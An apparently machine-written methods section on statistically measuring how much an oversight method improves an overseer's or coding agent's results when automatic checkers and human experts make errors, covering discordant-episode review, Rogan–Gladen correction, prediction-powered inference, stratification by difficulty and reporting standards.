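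### Reviewing only the disagreements

Most of this work is unnecessary when an overseer judges the same episodes with and without the method. If the overseer gives the same verdict both times, it is either right twice or wrong twice, so only discordant episodes, where the two verdicts differ, affect the gain. Because each verdict is either pass or fail, exactly one of the two verdicts on a discordant episode is right.

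Let b be the number of discordant episodes on which the verdict given with the method is right, c the number on which the verdict given without it is right, and N the number of all episodes. Then

true gain = (b − c) / N

Suppose there are 500 episodes and the overseer changes its verdict on 90.

| Who decides which verdict was right | With the method | Without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 50 | 40 | 10/500 = 2 points |
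| Experts | 70 | 20 | 50/500 = 10 points |

In the earlier hidden-gain example, all 90 discordant episodes are hard, and the checker is wrong on 36 of them (40%). Reviewing those 90 episodes recovers the full gain, so experts can skip the other 410. The experts only decide whether the agent's work is correct. They don't need to see the overseer's verdicts, because the researcher matches those to the experts' decisions afterwards.

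The result is exact for these 500 episodes, apart from any mistakes by the experts. As an estimate for other episodes of the same kind, it has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The shortcut gives only the gain. The researcher must also review some of the concordant episodes to find the overseer's accuracy in either condition, or the share of a performance gap that the method recovers. The shortcut also requires yes-or-no verdicts. If the overseer gives probabilities, every episode on which the probability changed can affect the score.

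A large experiment may have too many discordant episodes to review them all, but experts can review a random sample. Suppose 900 of 5,000 episodes are discordant, and experts side with the method on 156 of the 200 they review. The estimated gain is (0.78 − 0.22) × 900/5,000, or about 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points.

### How far wrong labels can move the result

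A wrong label on a discordant episode takes one away from b and adds it to c, or the reverse. It therefore changes b − c by 2 and the gain by 2/N. If at most k discordant episodes have wrong labels,

measured gain − 2k/N ≤ true gain ≤ measured gain + 2k/N

With 500 episodes, each wrong label changes the measured gain by 0.4 points. The checker's 36 mistakes in the example could have changed the gain by as much as 14.4 points. They lowered it by 8 points, because 28 of them counted against the method and 8 in its favour.

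This bound is useful even before an expert has reviewed any episodes. A measured gain of 2 points on 500 episodes disappears if five discordant episodes have wrong labels that all favour the method, and few checkers are accurate enough to rule that out.

A researcher can also stop reviewing once the remaining episodes can't change the sign of the gain. Suppose the experts have reviewed 60 of the 90 discordant episodes and sided with the method on 47 and against it on 13. The other 30 could all go either way, so the true gain lies between (34 − 30)/500 and (34 + 30)/500, or 0.8 and 12.8 points. The method therefore helped overall on these 500 episodes, whatever the remaining reviews show. Stopping early does not bias this conclusion, because the range already allows for every possible outcome of those reviews. The range does not account for how the method would do on new episodes, where the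 usual sampling error still applies.

### When the two conditions produce different work

In the pass-rate design, the agent attempts each task once with oversight and once without it. The two attempts can have different true outcomes even when the checker gives them the same verdict. For example, a critic might correct a faulty patch that the checker would have passed anyway. A researcher who reviewed only tasks with differing verdicts would miss that gain.

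The researcher should instead group the tasks in each band by their pair of verdicts (both attempts passed, both failed, only the first passed, or only the second passed), sample tasks from each of the four groups, and have experts review both attempts. Using the same tasks in both conditions helps because a task's difficulty affects both attempts and partly cancels out when the results are compared.

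If the oversight method chooses among attempts the agent has already made, review is needed only for tasks where it picks a different attempt from the one the agent would have submitted. On the other tasks, the work is identical with and without oversight, so the true outcome is the same and the task adds nothing to the gain.

### Correcting a rate with known error rates

Where experts cannot settle every relevant episode, the researcher has to estimate. The older approach is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Solving the earlier formula for a band's pass rate, p, gives the true success rate, q:

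q = (p − α) / (1 − α − β)

In the earlier example, the checker failed half of the correct hard attempts and passed 10% of the wrong ones, and the pass rate on hard tasks rose from 18% to 26%. The formula gives (0.18 − 0.10)/0.40 = 20% and (0.26 − 0.10)/0.40 = 40%, which are the true rates.

For an overseer's accuracy, the same reasoning means dividing the measured gain by 1 − 2e, where e is the checker's overall error rate. The hidden-gain example had two equal bands with e at 0.02 and 0.40, and a measured gain of 2 points. Using the average error rate of 0.21 gives 2/0.58, or 3.4 points. Correcting each band first gives a different answer:

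| Band | Measured gain | Divided by | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 2 | | 10 |

The pooled correction misses two thirds of the gain, and it can't undo a reversal because it multiplies the measured gain by a positive number. In the reversed-gain example, it would turn an apparent loss of 1.8 points into one of 3.1, when the method had really gained 6. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes the same danger in content moderation, where a correction goes wrong if the labelling model errs more on risky or widely seen posts. Most users of the formula have to assume that error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, states this assumption for its judge over 65,704 pairs of review comments.

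### What the correction costs

Dividing by 0.20 multiplies both the gain and its standard error by five. With 250 hard episodes in each condition, the measured gain on hard tasks is 4 points with a standard error of 4.5, and the corrected gain is 20 points with a standard error of 22. The correction centres the estimate on the right value but makes it no easier to distinguish from zero. At the 27% error rate roughly estimated for SWE-bench Verified tasks that take over an hour, the correction would slightly more than double the standard error.

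That calculation treats the error rate as known. If it comes from a random audit of 100 hard episodes that found 40 checker errors, a 95% interval for e runs from about 30% to 50%, which gives a multiplier anywhere from 2.5 to infinity. Very small audits can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended products exist in a catalogue, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it came out below zero.

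Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show this with real data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They took three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between chatbots, for which people had already chosen the better answer, and had two AI judges make the same choices. A correction could use only a random 10% of the human labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave 90% intervals that averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, depending on the judge and the chatbots. Intervals that wide are almost uninformative, because the rate must lie between 0 and 100%.

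The formula fails more badly when the researcher measures the error rates in one condition and uses them for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. By the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The AI judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows:

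| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered (PPI++), separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the shared correction to a result with the wrong sign made it nearly three times larger. In an oversight experiment, the two models correspond to the agent with the method and the agent without it. In the earlier example, a selector that favoured wrong solutions produced no true gain but a measured gain of 6 points. Correcting that gain with the error rates from the unaided condition would increase it to 15 points.

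In the judging design, the formula also assumes that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. The aid that made an overseer copy the checker had a measured gain of 37 points on hard tasks where the checker was wrong 40% of the time. Dividing by 0.20 gives an impossible gain of 185 points, so the researcher can see that something is wrong. If the overseer copied the checker less often, the corrected gain would look believable and the researcher would have no sign of the error.

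### Prediction-powered inference

The last row of the table uses a newer approach, *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It does not model the checker's errors. The researcher scores every episode with the checker, has experts score a random subset, and adds the average difference between the two scores on that subset:

estimate = checker's average over all episodes + average of (expert's score − checker's score) over reviewed episodes

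For the pass-rate example, the calculation on hard tasks would look like this if the reviewed subset reflected the whole band perfectly:

| | Pass rate | False fails found, per 100 reviewed | False passes found, per 100 reviewed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 18% | 10 | 8 | 18 + 10 − 8 = 20% |
| With the method | 26% | 20 | 6 | 26 + 20 − 6 = 40% |

The experts' reviews capture all the checker's mistakes, including those it shares with the overseer. For the aid that copied the checker, a random review would find that the gain measured by the experts was on average 56 points lower than the gain measured by the checker, and 37 − 56 gives the true loss of 19. The method requires only that the reviewed episodes be a random sample, or one with known weights, and that the experts be right. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) write in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*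 that a worse automatic judge gives "wider intervals, not invalid ones".

A refinement called PPI++ weights the checker's verdicts by how well they track the experts'. If the checker is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the experts' average. In the chatbot comparison by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, about a third as wide as the Rogan–Gladen intervals, and contained the true rate about as often as intended.

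With a pass-or-fail checker, a simple calculation does much the same thing. In the weighted table at the start of this section, an estimated 80 + 30 = 110 of the 400 hard attempts were correct, a success rate of 27.5%, compared with a pass rate of 25%. This estimate uses the share of correct work that experts find under each verdict. Chen and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no outcomes and large samples, the best-tuned PPI++ is equivalent to an estimate of this kind. A researcher who has done the two-sided audit therefore already has a corrected success rate for the band.

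PPI++ does not fully correct for a bad checker. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it recovered the right sign, but its estimate was three times too large and its confidence interval did not contain the true value.

### Evidence on correcting by band

Since errors vary with difficulty, the researcher should make the correction within each band, then average the results weighted by the band shares w_d. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) introduced a version of the method for this purpose. Later tests mostly group items by an automatic judge's scores rather than by task difficulty.

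Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, grouped items by the judge's confidence. They estimated a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and kept the error rates within a range that was plausible given the human labels. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested. Without the groups, the reduction was at most about 9%. The method helped most when human labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias.

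Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* how much of such a benefit comes from the grouping alone. They used datasets that people had labelled completely, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. As a baseline, they divided the items into ten groups by automatic score, took human labels for the same fraction of each group and averaged them. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. A well-spread sample and a weighted average of expert judgements should therefore be enough for most experimenters.

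Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to decide where to collect more. This usually improved their estimates for question-answering systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. More accurate estimates for each system also did not always make it easier to pick the best one, because a comparison depends on the error in the difference between estimates. The same applies to an oversight gain, which is also a difference.

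None of these studies tests the correction on coding agents with tasks grouped into difficulty bands by working time. Chen and colleagues leave difficulty-dependent error to future work.

### How many episodes to review

Suppose the researcher expects the method to raise true success on hard tasks from 20% to 40%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With expert review alone, the number of episodes needed in each condition is

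n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 79

With the checker's verdicts alone, the expected rise is from 18% to 26%, and the same formula gives about 417 episodes in each condition. Even with that many episodes, the measured gain would be 8 points instead of 20.

Combining the two reduces the number of reviews from 79 to about 64 at best. According to a formula in Shen and colleagues, even unlimited checker verdicts can reduce the variance by no more than the squared correlation between those verdicts and the true outcomes, which here is 17% without the method and 20% with it.

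The saving depends heavily on difficulty. If half the attempts in a band are correct, a checker that misjudges 2% of both correct and incorrect attempts can replace up to 92% of the expert reviews, but one that misjudges 40% of each can replace only 4%. Most of the reviewing should therefore go to the hard band. The easy band still needs some, because the researcher does not know in advance that the checker is reliable there. Liu and colleagues found that moving labels away from apparently safe groups could increase the error when human judgements in those groups varied more than the scores suggested. Martinon and colleagues advise at least 50 human labels in each group for ordinary confidence intervals, and resampling methods when there are fewer.

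These numbers assume one attempt at each of 79 different tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 45 that take over an hour. Making both attempts on the same tasks and repeating the attempts each help, but a researcher who expects a gain of less than 20 points will probably need hard tasks from more than one benchmark.

### When the experts are wrong

Everything so far treats the adjudicated outcome as the true one. But experts disagree, as the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro did over how many tasks were broken. When two reviewers give opposite answers, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. The two bankers who judged AI systems' investment-banking work agreed on 92.1% of criteria, so their average error rate was at least about 4%. High agreement doesn't prove a low error rate, because two reviewers can make the same mistake.

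Shared mistakes are most likely on hard and vague tasks, where the checker also errs most. Adding reviewers tends to average out the errors that Chew and colleagues attribute to the person or the circumstances, but not those caused by an ambiguous task.

Expert errors distort the gain in the same way as checker errors. If experts are wrong on 10% of the 90 discordant episodes, whichever verdict was right, they will side with the method on about 65 and against it on 25, and the measured gain will be 8 points instead of 10. If all nine mistakes favored the same side, the gain would be off by 3.6 points. An expert who tends to reject the same unusual solutions as the tests would make one-sided errors like these.

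Experts should therefore be allowed to say they cannot tell. Dong and colleagues allowed this, and 5 of their 150 episodes were left unclear. The discordant-episode calculation treats an undecided episode like an unreviewed one, so ten undecided episodes among 500 widen the range of possible gains by 2 percentage points in each direction. Reporting that wider range is more honest than forcing experts to guess.

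Seeing the checker's verdict can also sway a reviewer. When TeamBench hid the verdict from its AI judges, most of their agreement with one another disappeared. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed human labellers the AI judge's verdict, which pulls their labels towards it. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had engineers form their own view before they read the automated analysis. But they could already see the tests and the developers' solution, and a reviewer who starts from those may treat the developers' choices as requirements.

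It is sensible to have the expert study the task and the agent's work, and record a judgement, before seeing the tests. The expert still needs to see the failing test afterwards, because a failing test sometimes reveals a real bug. The researcher shows it and asks whether the task as stated requires what the test checks. Comparing the two answers shows how often the test changed the expert's mind, and in which direction.

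Sending experts only the episodes on which an AI auditor contradicts the checker saves money and finds many checker errors per hour of work, but it misses every case in which the auditor and the checker are both wrong. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in *Veritas*, reviewing by hand every constructed solution whose verdict contradicted its intended label. Reviewing a small random sample of the episodes on which the auditor and checker agree would show how common these shared errors are.

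### What a paper should report

Readers first need the measured gain in each difficulty band, with its interval, the number of episodes and how the researcher chose the bands. The paper can then give an overall figure, with the band shares used to calculate it. In the judging design, it should also give the number of discordant episodes so that readers can apply the 2/N bound.

The report should next give the audited false-fail and false-pass rates for each band, with intervals and the number of reviews behind them. One combined accuracy figure is not enough. In the pass-rate design, the rates should appear separately for each condition. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference between conditions in 1 − α − β, and treating an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning against a shared correction. An interval that includes zero is weaker evidence that a shared correction is safe.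 In a second comparison, on mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and this check looked favourable, but the shared correction still produced a false difference between them.

The corrected gain should stand beside the measured one, not replace it. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits set for a job, presents its unadjusted estimate as the main result and the error-adjusted one as a sensitivity analysis. A researcher who could afford only a small audit, or none, can still show how the gain depends on the error rate. For the hidden-gain example, with measured gains of zero on easy tasks and 4 points on hard ones, the table would be:

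| Assumed checker error on hard tasks | Corrected gain, hard tasks | Corrected gain, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 27% | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 44% | 33 | 17 |

The table stops at 44% because the overseer's measured accuracy with the method was 56% on hard tasks. If that figure is taken at face value, any higher checker error rate would put the overseer's true accuracy above 100%. The table also assumes that the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the checker's, and the researcher should say why that is plausible, for instance because the overseer never saw the tests. In the pass-rate design, the equivalent table varies α and β separately in each condition.

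If the plausible error rates for the hard band extend to nearly 50%, no correction can recover the gain for that band. The researcher should then claim a gain only for the bands where the checker is reliable, and state that the experiment did not measure the gain on hard tasks.
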